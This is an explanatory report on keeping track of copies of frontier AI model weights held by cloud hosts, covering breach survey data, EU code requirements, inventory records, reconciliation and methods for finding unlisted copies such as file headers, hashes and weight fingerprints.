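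In each edition, breaches of scattered data took longer than average to resolve, as one would expect if people who do not know where all their data is need longer to work out what an attacker reached. The difference shrank from 35 days in 2025 to 9 days in 2026, and the share of such breaches has fallen since 2024. Ponemon recruits different organisations each year, so neither change is good evidence of a trend.

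### Attacks on AI models

IBM (2026) states that more than 20 per cent of organisations reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. ComplexDiscovery puts the figure at 21 per cent, up from 13 per cent in 2025. This figure covers a much wider range of incidents than attempts to steal weights.

The most common causes, at 27 per cent each, were cloud misconfigurations and compromised applications, plug-ins or programming interfaces connected to the AI. The costliest type of attack, at $6.07 million on average, was model inversion, which IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) describes as using a model's answers to reconstruct its training data. Prompt injection, or putting malicious instructions into a model's input, came second at $5.89 million. An attacker can carry out either attack without holding the weights. IBM and ComplexDiscovery do not list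 theft of weights as an incident type, though some thefts could fall under misconfiguration.

IBM reports that 92 per cent of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. Across the whole sample, only 40 per cent used access controls on AI models and data, and just 37 per cent encrypted sensitive data both in storage and in transit. The other 63 per cent may include companies that encrypt their disks but not their network traffic. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that a forgotten copy is encrypted.

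Most of these organisations use AI rather than develop it. Frontier developers and the largest cloud providers probably do better on both measures. A customer that runs a model in its own data centre may be more like the organisations surveyed.

### What a survey of breached organisations can show

Ponemon studies only organisations that had a breach and found out about it, so its results describe breaches but don't show how many organisations have shadow data or how much it adds to their risk. For example, two groups of 1,000 organisations could each have 100 breaches, 35 of them involving shadow data, even if 900 organisations in the first group had shadow data and only 50 in the second did. A survey of the breached organisations would find the same 35 per cent in both groups. But about 4 per cent of the organisations with shadow data in the first group would have had such a breach, compared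 with 70 per cent in the second.

It is also unclear how much shadow data contributes to the longer times and higher costs. Large, complicated organisations probably have more shadow data and take longer to investigate any breach. In the 2024 edition, breaches with shadow data lasted 64 days longer than those without. Breaches of data in several environments lasted 59 days longer than breaches of data held only on premises. Because the two gaps are so similar, both may partly reflect how complicated the organisation is. Finding and deleting the shadow data might therefore save much less than 64 days.

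The survey also depends on what people noticed and remember. An undetected theft from a forgotten backup never enters the sample, and an organisation that misjudged which copy the attacker took would give the wrong answer. Both errors would tend to make the 35 per cent too low. The cost figures are also rough, because Ponemon asked people to mark their estimates on a line between a lower and an upper limit instead of collecting accounting records.

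IBM says that margins of error do not apply to the 35 per cent figure because its sample was not random. A random sample of the same size, 604, would give a margin of about 4 percentage points either way. IBM did not test whether the organisations that declined to take part were different, and it believes that the sample leans towards organisations with more mature security or privacy programmes. Such organisations might have less shadow data than others, which would be another reason to think the figure is too low, but they might also be better at recognising it after a breach. ComplexDiscovery makes a similar point about the 2026 findings on AI governance, saying that this design makes it impossible to determine the direction and size of any bias.

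The study's sponsor, IBM, also has an interest in the findings. IBM's *Hidden risk of shadow data and shadow AI*, an article on the 2024 findings, recommends data security posture management (DSPM), software that searches cloud accounts for sensitive data. IBM sells DSPM products and advertises one of them, Guardium, beneath its article on the 2026 edition. Security teams have an interest in alarming figures too, and SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes the study as one that they "quietly use to justify next year's budget".

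ComplexDiscovery notes that none of this makes the data wrong. IBM publishes the study's limitations in some detail, and its interest is more likely to affect which questions Ponemon asks and which results get attention than the answers. However, ComplexDiscovery found inconsistencies in the 2026 edition. For example, IBM puts the cost of model inversion at 18 per cent above that of the average breach, but its figures imply about 22 per cent.

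Scans of cloud accounts would be better evidence than interviews because software can count old or unlisted copies without relying on anyone's memory, whether or not the organisation has had a breach. But scans also have a selection problem, because a company that sells scanning software mostly sees the accounts of its customers, who may have bought it because they already suspected a problem.

### What carries over to weights

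Weights should be easier to track than typical business data. Many of the breaches in these studies involved personal information, which can be scattered over thousands of small files, whereas a developer has relatively few models and can name all of them. An employee is also much less likely to upload a terabyte of weights to an unofficial bucket than a customer spreadsheet. IBM's examples of shadow data are therefore probably a poor guide to how developers lose track of weights.

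The value of weights is limited reassurance that companies will keep them secure. Intellectual property, which companies presumably care about, was among the stolen or compromised data in 43 per cent of breaches in IBM's 2024 report and 33 per cent in its 2025 report. Security Management gives 32 per cent for 2026.

Automatic copying affects model weights in almost the same way as other data, because backup schedules apply to a disk whatever it contains, and incremental snapshots make even a terabyte of weights cheap to keep.

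The risk of missing a copy probably depends more on the number of processes that make copies than on the number of copies. The example with 786 copies includes 180 snapshots and three staging copies. If staff had an independent 1 per cent chance of overlooking each of these 183 copies, the chance of missing at least one would be 84 per cent. But staff who know about a snapshot schedule can usually find all the snapshots it makes. The 183 copies come from nine sources: three snapshot schedules, three rules for copying snapshots to another region, and three staging systems. With the same 1 per cent chance of overlooking each source, the chance of missing at least one is about 9 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance for each, it is 37 per cent. These rates are only illustrative, but they show why a developer should ask a host about its schedules and rules as well as its current files.

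The 2024 study was not designed to measure copies of hosted weights that the host tracks but the developer does not. A host with a complete record of its snapshots would be right to say that it has no shadow data, but any snapshot missing from the developer's inventory would still be an untracked copy.

For these reasons, 35 per cent is not a usable estimate of the chance that a given host has an untracked copy of a model. The chance could be much lower at a host that built its serving system around a few controlled copies, or much higher at one that applies general-purpose backups to everything. IBM advises security teams to assume that their organisations have unmanaged data. The same assumption is sensible for weights, at least until the host can show which backup schedules, replication rules and test systems have access to them.

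## Keeping an inventory of every copy

An inventory is a maintained record of every known copy of a model's weights. The plainest published requirement to keep one is in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which AI developers can sign to help show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code calls for "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations", which developers should achieve by keeping a secure internal registry of the devices and locations that hold the weights. The requirement is in the safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

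### What the EU code covers

The registry requirement, in Appendix 4.2, applies to "unreleased" weights, a term the code does not define. On a narrow reading, it covers only models that customers cannot use yet, so it would exclude the weights of a model on sale through Amazon's Bedrock. On a broader reading, it covers all weights that the developer has not published. The broader reading is more likely to be right, because signatories agree to protect a model throughout its life, including after it goes on sale, and under the code, readers should interpret its terms in light of their purpose.

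A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible, since a thief gains little by stealing something worse than a free alternative. However, the code does not explain how to compare models with different strengths. For example, a closed model might be worse than an open one at most tasks but better at finding security flaws.

For models that are not exempt, the duty lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. In the earlier example with 786 copies, the duty would presumably continue until the last of the 183 leftover copies was gone. A developer that had forgotten about the staging copies would wrongly think it had finished.

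The code also requires signatories to send an initial report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models, within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Such breaches include unauthorised access to the weights, even if nobody transfers them elsewhere, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to start the five-day period. The initial report gives the dates of the incident, the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response, as far as the developer knows them. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

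A developer with a good inventory can quickly look up who was responsible for the stolen copy and which key protected it. Without one, the developer may spend most of the five days finding out whose copy it was. A developer would probably have to report a theft from a forgotten, unprotected backup, even if it argued that the theft was not exfiltration because the code's definition refers to weights in "their secure storage". Exfiltration is only one example of the breaches that signatories must report.

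### Whether an internal registry reaches a host's copies

The registry is "internal" in that the developer keeps it. It has to list all devices and locations, with no exception for machines owned by others, so a host's copies appear to be within its scope. But Appendix 4 does not mention cloud providers or require a host to tell the developer what it has stored. The code's introduction encourages developers to cooperate with licensees and other companies that build on their models, which may involve agreements to share information. Whether the registry lists a host's snapshots therefore depends on the contract between the two companies.

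A registry of devices and locations is also less detailed than a list of copies. In the earlier example, one line for a region's snapshot storage could cover 60 copies of the model. That line might satisfy the measure's wording, but the developer could hardly claim to account for every copy if it did not know whether there were 60 or 600. Signatories may replace the registry with another measure that achieves the same objective if they justify the change to the AI Office.

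OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require companies that host and run AI models to secure the systems they control. This would give hosts their own duty, but a host could secure its backups without telling the developer that they exist.

### What other standards and company policies ask for

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, dated March 2026, and is meant to stop attacks by the most capable states. It confines the weights to "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each sit in a single facility and run only approved, signed software. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so copying out the whole model would take impractically long. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media, and the inventory should list each of those drives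 as a further copy.

The draft calls for an inventory of suppliers but not of copies. A later version may add one, because the first covers only measures that take years to prepare. The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, a US catalogue of security controls, which already has a control (CM-12) for documenting where specified information is stored. The draft is written for a developer whose models carry out AI research internally on a network with no outside connections. Few of its restrictions would suit a model that several cloud companies sell to the public.

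In their NIST draft on AI data centres, which analyses threats and gaps in existing guidance, Guo and Tomlinson do not ask operators to list copies of weights either. They come closest when they call for chain-of-custody records that follow data from its arrival to its influence on a model's weights. An inventory of weights would begin roughly where those records end. They also point out that audits traditionally examine a system at one moment, which works poorly when models and storage change all the time. They recommend automatic, real-time logging, which would also benefit an inventory.

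The 2024 RAND report is stricter than either draft because it calls for regular searches at SL2 and has an approval rule for new copies at SL3. Security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, citing the *Financial Times*, so it is unclear whether either company fully applies the approval rule.

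Developers' published policies are a poor guide to whether they count copies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. One common element is weight security, which the paper defines as measures to keep unauthorised people from accessing the weights. That definition does not mention counting copies, and a developer could commit to weight security without counting them.

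A developer may have an inventory even if it doesn't mention one in a policy or in the system card it publishes with a new model. Under the EU code, signatories describe their security measures to the AI Office but publish at most a summary, and they may remove anything from it that would weaken security. Customers and outside researchers who want to know whether a developer has an inventory will usually have to ask.

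### Deciding what counts as a copy

A developer first needs a rule for what belongs in the inventory. One workable rule is to list any file that would let someone who also had any key it needs run the model or a version with much of its capability. This includes encrypted copies, since a thief who takes the file today may get the key later.

The test also covers most derived copies, which are changed versions that keep the model's capability. The EU code's glossary likewise treats versions fine-tuned for different purposes as versions of the same model. The table applies the test to the cases most likely to cause arguments.

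| Item | Does it count? | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised or compiled build | Yes | Its own entry, with a link to the original |
| Fine-tuned version with full weights | Yes | Its own entry, with a link to the original |
| Adapter (a small file with only the changes from fine-tuning) | Not alone | A note on the entry for the base model |
| Model split across several disks | Yes | One entry that names every disk |
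| Saved GPU memory or crash dump | Yes, unless someone has confirmed that it contains no weights | Its own entry |
| Weights in the memory of a running GPU | No | An entry for the cluster |
| Smaller model trained on the original's answers | No | A separate model, with its own inventory if it needs protection |

The inventory needs a minimum size for fragments, or staff would have to record every half-finished download. Nevo and colleagues advise assuming that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of the file, so the minimum should be no higher than that. For a 1 TB model, staff would record any fragment of 100 GB or more. They should add together the sizes of smaller fragments stored in the same place.

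One inventory entry can cover many copies. Snapshots from one schedule share an owner, a location and usually a key, so a single entry can describe the schedule and state how many snapshots to expect. The 786 copies in the example would need only 15 entries, one for each of the nine sources of snapshots and staging copies, the three primary copies and the three clusters with caches. Staff can realistically keep that many up to date.

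### What an entry contains

The entry below is for an invented set of snapshots that a host keeps in a second region.

| Field | Sample entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model X, release 3, eight-bit build | Shows what a thief would have |
| Hash | Starts with 9f2c; the original's starts with 41ab | Ties the copy to exact contents and to its original |
| Form and source | 30 daily disk snapshots, which rule R7 copies from region A | Identifies the process to change or stop |
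| Location | Host's cloud, region B | Tells staff where to look |
| Account | host-backup-02 | Shows whose administrators can restore the copy |
| Key | Key number k-17 in the host's key service | Shows which copies depend on the same key |
| Owner | Storage manager at the host; weights custodian at the developer | Gives each company someone to ask |
| Purpose | Recovery if region A fails | Helps to decide whether the copy is still necessary |
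| Expiry | Each snapshot after 30 days; rule R7 on 31 March 2027 | Sets a date for removal |
| Last check | 1 December 2026: the host listed 30 snapshots | Shows how far to trust the entry |

A hash identifies a file's exact contents, so a quantised build needs its own hash as well as a link to the original's. Large models usually consist of many files, and the simplest way to get one hash for the whole model is to hash a list of the files' individual hashes. Staff should compute these hashes when they put the weights on a disk, because checking the weights inside a snapshot later generally means restoring the snapshot first.

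The key field should contain the key's name or number, never the key itself. If an attacker gains permission to use key k-17, the developer can search this field to find every copy that the attacker might be able to read.

The expiry field for a snapshot schedule needs two dates: when each snapshot will be deleted and when the schedule itself will end. A daily schedule may delete each snapshot after 30 days, but it will keep making new ones until someone stops it. An entry with only the first date would make the copies look temporary, even though there would always be 30 of them.

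### Recording copies when someone makes them

Recording a copy on the day someone makes it is much easier than identifying it a year later. The most reliable way to do this is to make an inventory entry a condition of access. When an engineer requests permission to read the weights so they can put them on a test system, the approval system creates the entry before granting permission. Guo and Tomlinson recommend that a person give final approval before a model goes into production, and that approval would be another natural point to create entries.

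Automatic copies need a different approach because nobody requests permission for each one. The host can label every disk that contains weights with the disk's inventory number and set the backup software to copy that label to snapshots. Whoever sets up a backup schedule or replication rule for a labelled disk should add an inventory entry for that schedule or rule. Labels also make copies easier to find later, although an engineer can forget to add them and an attacker can remove them.

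### Getting the host's records

For copies that only the host can see, the developer should agree on how to get the information before the weights leave its own systems. A contract could require the host to:

- supply a regular list of all stored copies, including those in backup, test and standby accounts
- disclose the schedules, replication rules and cache settings that apply to machines with the weights
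- give notice before it introduces a new kind of copy or moves copies to a different account
- let an independent auditor check the list against the host's systems
- report a suspected theft within a day or two
- impose the same terms on any subcontractor that stores the weights.

The deadline for suspected thefts is included because the EU's five days run from when the developer learns of the incident. If the host investigates privately for a month before telling the developer, the developer might still comply with the rule, even though the authorities will have heard nothing in that time. The final term is particularly important when a smaller cloud company runs the model for someone else's customers. Thiergart and colleagues similarly require developers to pass security terms down to subcontractors, though they are mainly concerned with hardware suppliers.

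A host could reasonably object to sharing a detailed list of accounts and storage systems, because the list takes work to produce and reveals how the host protects its other customers. The host could instead keep the full list itself and give the developer only the number of copies of each type, with entry numbers and expiry dates. An auditor would then check those figures against the full list. The developer would learn less, but it would still notice if 30 snapshots became 45.

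### Checking the inventory against reality

Reconciliation means comparing the inventory with the copies that exist. Staff at the host list the copies they can find, staff at the developer match them to entries, and together they investigate the differences. A copy with no entry is untracked, and someone has to decide whether to record it or delete it. An entry with no copy may mean only that the copy expired on time, but it may also mean that someone moved the copy or that the host's list is incomplete. A count that is too high is often a sign that an expiry rule failed. For example, if the host listed 34 snapshots for the sample entry, four had probably outlived their 30 days.

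How often to take an inventory depends on how long the copies last. If an engineer makes a test copy at a random time and deletes it after two days, a check every 30 days has only about a 7 per cent chance of catching it. A weekly check raises this to 29 per cent, and a daily check will always find it. Even a daily check can miss copies that last only a few hours, so the host should use its management log to find those.

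Two independent lists can also be used to estimate roughly how many copies both have missed. Suppose the host lists 100 copies and a separate search finds 80, of which 64 are also on the host's list. The search found 64 per cent of the host's copies. If it found the same share of all copies, there are about 125 in total (80 divided by 0.64). The two lists together contain 116, so about nine copies are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because a copy that is hard for the host to find, such as one in an abandoned account, tends to be hard for the search to find too.

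### A complete list or a limit on locations

A developer could instead restrict where weights may exist, without counting the copies inside the permitted area. Weights suit this approach better than most secrets do. In a report on protecting research insights, RAND notes that weights "can be centralized and secured", whereas insights are spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. The restriction also protects against copies nobody thought of. If the decryption key works only in three approved accounts, an encrypted snapshot in a fourth account is unreadable there, even if nobody has listed it.

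The strictest limits make it hard to sell a model widely. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities built to run models under the threat of theft by the most advanced states. RAND believes these facilities are possible with existing technology, but their limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would not suit most customers. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

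Another option is to lock the weights to approved hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that hardware-enforced protection could greatly reduce the number of ways to attack weights. OPAQUE has published an open standard for this, the Weight Custody Manifest. Its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026). If such a system worked reliably, a stray encrypted copy would be of little use to a thief, and the developer could concentrate on tracking approved machines and keys.

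The main objection to a complete list is that it would show an intruder where every copy is, which copies have gone longest without a check, and whom to deceive to reach them. The EU code's requirement that the registry be secure seems to recognise this risk. The risk is reduced because an intruder with an administrator's login can usually list the snapshots in that account anyway, so the inventory would mainly add information about other accounts and hosts.

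The developer can reduce this risk by storing the inventory away from the systems it describes, splitting it by host and logging every search. Most staff need only the entries for their own systems. The developer should also prevent unauthorized changes, since an intruder who could edit the inventory might add an entry that makes a stolen copy look legitimate.

Limiting where copies can be stored cannot fully replace an inventory. Someone still has to check for copies outside the permitted locations, and when the developer retires a model, it needs to know which copies to delete inside them. For most hosted models, it is probably best to restrict the locations first, using permissions and keys, and then list the copies that remain. A developer with time for only one should choose the limit if its cloud platform can enforce it automatically. A limit that exists only as a written policy is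 less useful than an inventory, because nobody will know when someone breaks it.

### How inventories fail

Inventories often become inaccurate soon after they are created, most obviously because of short-lived caches. A host that adds serving machines in the morning and removes them at night may create and delete hundreds of copies in a day, so a list of individual machines would be out of date within hours. A single entry for the cluster, with a count taken directly from its management software, will stay accurate for longer. That count may still miss some copies, such as caches that individual teams manage in KServe or weights on a failed machine's disk.

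Copies made by the host's own staff are harder to catch. Suppose a server keeps crashing and a support engineer takes a snapshot of its disk to investigate. The engineer copies the snapshot to a support account, solves the problem and moves on. The engineer already had the necessary permissions, so the copy didn't go through the developer's approval system. The regular list may not include the support account, since nobody expected weights there. The host could prevent this by requiring a second person to approve snapshots of any disk that holds the weights. If that would slow urgent repairs too much, the host could allow the snapshot but automatically create an inventory entry that expires within a few days.

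Reorganisations can make accurate inventory entries out of date. Companies merge, rename and transfer accounts between teams, and the person in the owner field may leave. If a host moves its backup account to a different division, the script that produces the monthly list may lose access to it. The snapshots would vanish from the list as if they had expired, while the schedule went on making new ones. Staff should therefore treat a sudden drop in the number of copies as seriously as a sudden rise, and close an entry only when they have evidence that the copy was deleted. Each entry should also name a job title or team as its owner, so that someone is still responsible for the copy after an employee leaves.

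## Searching for copies that nobody listed

An inventory misses copies that people or programs make outside the approval process, such as a snapshot that a support engineer took and forgot, so someone has to search for them. Companies already use data security posture management (DSPM) software to search their cloud accounts for ordinary business data. But the scanners that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer look mainly for text such as names and card numbers, and they generally do not read model files. To find stray weights, a host needs other methods, most of which are fairly simple.

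### How DSPM works

DSPM tools differ in detail, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. An administrator connects an account by creating a role that lets the scanner in. According to Microsoft's *Support and prerequisites for data security posture management*, connecting an AWS account to Microsoft's security product, Defender for Cloud, takes administrator permission on that account.
2. The scanner lists the data stores in the account, such as buckets and databases.
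3. It reads some of the contents. Microsoft's *About data security posture management* describes an algorithm that selects the containers likely to hold sensitive data and samples up to 20 MB of each file in them. In databases, it samples 300 to 1,024 rows from certain tables.
4. It compares the samples with patterns for different types of sensitive data. In Google's tool, an administrator chooses the patterns in an "inspection template".
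5. It adds information about permissions and network settings to work out who could reach the data. Defender can show an "attack path", for example from a virtual machine on the open internet to a sensitive bucket.
6. It reports the results. Google Cloud's *Overview of sensitive data discovery* describes one profile for each bucket, with a summary for each group of similar file types.

Some scanners can also read a virtual machine's disks without installing anything on the machine. Microsoft says that Defender copies a snapshot of the disk, examines the copy in an isolated environment in the same region, and then deletes the copy. This matters for weights because many secondary copies are on disks and in snapshots.

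In these accounts, the vendors describe what their tools examine, but not what share of the sensitive data the tools find. Microsoft concedes that its discovery process "might not detect all types" of sensitive information. A host that wants a detection rate for weights will probably have to measure it itself.

### Why these scanners miss weights

Weights are long runs of binary numbers, which turn into gibberish if a program reads them as text. They lack patterns like the predictable length and check digit of a payment card number, or the word "passport" that often appears near a passport number.

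Most scanners do not inspect model weight files. Google Cloud's *Supported file types and scanning modes* puts files with extensions such as .safetensors, .gguf and .pt in a group called "AI Models", and files with no recognised extension in a group called "Unknown". The discovery service scans neither group. The file types that Microsoft lists are mostly office documents, text and tables, and include no weight formats. Macie, the equivalent AWS tool for buckets, skips any format it does not support and counts the file as "unclassifiable", according to AWS's *Supported storage classes and formats*.

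The scanners can still provide clues. Google's summary shows which buckets contain files with model extensions, and Macie reports the number and total size of unclassifiable files in each bucket. A test bucket with 1 TB of unclassifiable files is worth checking, although these files may be videos, which Macie also can't classify.

Staff can also search for the small text files that usually accompany a model, such as a configuration file that describes its architecture. These files are often in JSON, which the Microsoft and AWS tools can both read, so a custom pattern based on the developer's own configuration file might lead staff to the folder with the weights. By default, Google's tool applies a changed template only to future scans, so staff who add a pattern should also schedule a new scan of existing buckets.

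### Tools that claim to recognise models

Security companies now sell AI security posture management (AI-SPM) software as a separate category from data security posture management (DSPM). Wiz, which sells AI-SPM software, writes in *AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)* that DSPM covers personal data, health data and secrets such as passwords, while AI-SPM finds AI services and self-hosted models.

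AWS launched an AI inventory in its Security Hub product on 14 July 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The inventory can find models on virtual machines and in container images, mainly by checking lists of the software on them. But AWS's *AI Inventory in Security Hub* says the tool detects only Hugging Face and Ollama models (Ollama is a program for running open models), and only in their default cache folders or in folders an administrator has specified. The tool gives copies of the same model a shared identifier, so an administrator can list them together. This would help a company find where its staff run an open model, but it would not find a closed model in a backup bucket, because the search for self-hosted models does not cover buckets.

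Palo Alto Networks' Prisma Cloud similarly searches for model files on virtual machines in all three major clouds, according to *Unmanaged AI Models*. It supports 13 model families, including Llama and Qwen, and Hugging Face is the only supported source of models.

Microsoft's model scanner recognises more formats, but it is mainly for finding malware and exposed passwords inside models. According to Microsoft's *AI model security (Preview)*, it scans only models registered in Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service for building and managing models, so someone has already listed them. Another Palo Alto Networks product needs even more information in advance, because staff using the method in *Scan a Model from Object Storage* have to provide the model's address.

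For office computers, Splunk's detection rule *LLM Model File Creation* raises an alert when a file in a common model format appears on a Windows machine. A frontier model is unlikely to fit on a laptop, but a small quantised model might.

These products mostly help companies find unapproved open models or check approved ones for malware. None is designed to find every copy of one closed model across a host's buckets, disks and backups. A host will probably have to write part of that search itself.

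### Finding files that have not changed much

The first few bytes usually identify a weights file, whatever its name. The three common formats all store the weights as tensors, which are blocks of numbers such as the matrix for one layer.

- **Safetensors:** The first eight bytes give the length of a header. The header must begin with an opening brace, and it lists the name, number type and shape of every tensor, as Docs.rs' *Crate safetensors* explains.
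- **GGUF:** The first four bytes spell "GGUF". The specification, in Debian's *gguf.md*, then requires a header with the tensors' names and dimensions, along with details such as the architecture.
- **PyTorch:** By default, PyTorch saves a model as an uncompressed ZIP archive that contains a file called data.pkl and a folder called data. Word documents are also ZIP archives, so a search has to check the names inside.

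The GGUF marker rarely appears by chance, but an opening brace in the ninth byte is weak evidence of a safetensors file, since about one in 256 files of random data would have one there. A search for safetensors files should also check that the stated header length is plausible and that the header lists tensors.

A search for unlisted copies doesn't have to read the weights. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* shows how a short program can fetch only the header of a remote safetensors file, in two small requests. Reading the first 16 bytes of a million files would transfer 16 MB, plus network overhead, and the program could then fetch full headers for the few that look like models.

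The header also helps to identify the model in a file, because the developer can compare the tensor shapes listed there with those of its own model. Renaming the file or its tensors does not change the shapes. Fine-tuning usually doesn't change them either, so the comparison can also find fine-tuned versions, which belong in the inventory. Unrelated models can share an architecture, so matching shapes are a reason to investigate but do not prove that a file is a copy.

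A hash can confirm that a file is a copy of the weights if the file is identical to the original. Computing the hash requires reading the whole file, which takes about 17 minutes for 1 TB at 1 gigabyte per second. Even a harmless change to the header produces a different hash. Hashing each tensor separately is more robust, because those hashes still match if someone converts the file to another format or divides it differently without altering the numbers.

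Size is a less precise clue, but a search can check it without opening any files. The search has to allow for quantised builds, which are smaller. A 1 TB model might be stored as 200 files of 5 GB each, so the search should add up the file sizes in each folder. If the inventory's minimum size is 100 GB, the search can start with every folder above that size.

Saved GPU memory and crash dumps may contain weights with no recognisable header. To find these, the developer could pick short sequences of bytes from the weights and search for them. For a 1 TB model, taking one 32-byte sequence every 100 MB gives 10,000 sequences, which total 320 KB. Any unbroken piece of the file a little over 100 MB long would contain at least one. The method is slow because it has to read all the stored data, and it fails if the serving software has converted or rearranged the weights.

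### Finding derived copies

Quantisation and fine-tuning change the individual weights, so neither hashes nor byte sequences will match. Researchers have developed "fingerprints" based on broader statistics, mainly to settle disputes over whether one company's model is secretly a modified version of another's. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) describes the simplest method, which compares the standard deviation of the numbers in each weight matrix between models.

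Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use a similar measure of each matrix's overall magnitude:

t(W) = √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …)

Here, w₁, w₂ and so on are all the weights in the matrix W. For each type of matrix, a program calculates t in every layer, which gives a sequence of numbers for the model. It then measures the correlation between two models' sequences and averages the correlations over the types of matrix. A score near 1 means the magnitudes rise and fall through the layers in almost the same way in both models. Rounding each weight to fewer bits should barely affect the totals, so the method ought to work on many quantised copies.

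Chen and colleagues tested the method on over 110 pairs of open models. It and three earlier methods all gave high scores to models derived from the same base. The new method was better mainly at distinguishing unrelated models from different-sized models in the same series. Someone looking for stray copies needs that mainly to avoid false alarms, so an older and simpler method may be good enough.

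Heavier changes to the weights make a copy harder to identify. *SELF* (2025) tested fingerprinting methods on six fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. Its own method identified all six, while two versions of an earlier method missed some. *FNF* (2026) says existing methods have mostly overlooked "weight repackaging", in which someone adds layers to a model or widens its existing parts, then trains it further.

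Other fingerprints compare the models' internal activity as they process the same text. These can mistake unrelated models for relatives. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with seven open models. Similarity between unrelated models averaged 0.69, even after a correction for statistical bias. On the same scale, an earlier method treats models scoring below 0.5 as unrelated. That method rated one small Qwen model as more similar to an unrelated model than to its own chat version.

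Tang and colleagues instead measure how the model's internal state changes from one layer to the next. They report that this fingerprint still works after fine-tuning, pruning (removing some of the weights), quantisation and merging with other models. It takes up less than 0.3 MiB, but producing it requires running the suspect model. A frontier model needs several free GPUs to run, so the method is practical for examining a few suspicious files but not for searching a cloud.

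Both groups worked with open models, and the seven in Tang and colleagues' comparison had only about 2 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over fully to frontier models. But many of the hardest cases involve someone trying to disguise a model's origin. Nobody disguises an ordinary backup or a forgotten test copy, so searching by file headers and sizes should find most of those. Fingerprints matter more if an insider may have hidden a copy.

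The table gives a rough guide to which methods still work after a single change.

| Method | Renamed | Split into pieces | Quantised | Encrypted, with no access to the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File extension | No | If the pieces keep it | Usually | If the name is visible and unchanged |
| Format header | Yes | First piece only, unless each has a header | If the search covers the new format | No |
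| Size | Yes | If the search adds up the pieces | If the search allows for smaller files | Yes |
| Tensor shapes | Yes | Partly | Usually | No |
| Hash of the whole file | Yes | No | No | No |
| Short byte sequences | Yes | For large pieces | No | No |
| Tensor statistics | Yes | If enough whole tensors remain | Usually | No |

Encryption blocks most of these methods only if the scanner lacks permission to use the key. Cloud storage usually decrypts a file automatically for a program with the right permissions, so a scanner that has them can read the file normally.

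### Searches that read no contents

Searching the records a cloud platform already keeps is a sensible place to start. Staff can learn a lot from these records, and searching them takes little time or money and doesn't require read access to the weights.

Storage bills cover every account the organisation pays for, including ones the security team has forgotten. An extra terabyte in a test account should stand out. Bills are much less useful for counting copies, because incremental snapshots add very little to them. They also omit copies on disks that come with a rented machine at no extra charge.

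Staff can find some unlisted copies by checking the list of snapshots in each account and region. The list normally shows each snapshot's date and the original disk's size and identifier. If staff keep the identifiers of all disks that have ever held weights, they can pick out the snapshots of those disks, even disks deleted months ago. A snapshot copied to another region may no longer show the original disk's identifier, in which case the disk's size and the copy's description are the next best clues.

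Container registries keep a manifest for each package, a small file that lists the package's parts with their sizes and hashes. A program can read thousands of manifests without downloading any packages. Few ordinary programs come in packages larger than 100 GB, so the largest packages are worth checking first. If two packages contain the same part, its hash will match in both manifests even if the packages have different names, unless someone compressed the part differently in one of them.

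The key service's log can help uncover copies that the other lists miss, because it records which accounts and programs have used the key that protects the weights. A request from an unfamiliar account may mean that someone using that account has a copy. But a backup that nobody has opened may not appear in recent entries, and a copy re-encrypted under a different key will appear only in the entries for that key.

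File names and sizes may be enough to find copies in ordinary storage. Microsoft's data catalogue, Purview, has a basic scan level that collects only such details. The results can narrow a search from millions of files to a few hundred, so the scanner has to open only those.

### Where searches fail

A scanner can search only the accounts connected to it. It can miss accounts that came with an acquired business or that an engineer opened with a credit card. Developers also cannot connect the accounts in which Amazon's Bedrock holds their models, so Amazon has to search those. The developer can help by supplying hashes, tensor shapes and byte sequences, which reveal little to a company that already has the weights.

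Connecting an account may not let a tool scan everything in it. Microsoft lists 15 AWS regions in which Defender can examine buckets, but not Hong Kong, Cape Town or Zurich, although Defender can examine AWS databases there. Macie does not analyse files in Glacier Deep Archive, a cheap class of AWS storage for old data, or in Express One Zone, a fast class. AWS also notes that Macie retrieves only the latest version of each file. If a bucket keeps old versions, someone could replace a weights file with an empty one, and Macie would examine the empty file while the weights remained in the bucket as an older version.

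Encryption can hide the copies that a careful team has tried to protect. Defender can read data in AWS buckets encrypted with AWS's key service, but not if the customer manages the key. Many companies would manage the key themselves for something as valuable as weights. The files may still appear in a list of names and sizes, but staff would need a different tool to confirm what they are. A volume that an engineer encrypted with separate software is harder to identify, because the file names are also hidden and its size may be the only clue.

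Many tools skip large files to save time and money, which is reasonable for documents but a serious weakness for weights. Microsoft's model scanner cannot handle files over 10 GB, so it could scan a 1 TB model split into 5 GB files but would skip the same model split into 20 GB files. AWS's tool for scanning backups for malware has a similar limit. *Quotas for Malware Protection for Backup* lists a maximum snapshot size of 2 TB, which customers cannot raise.

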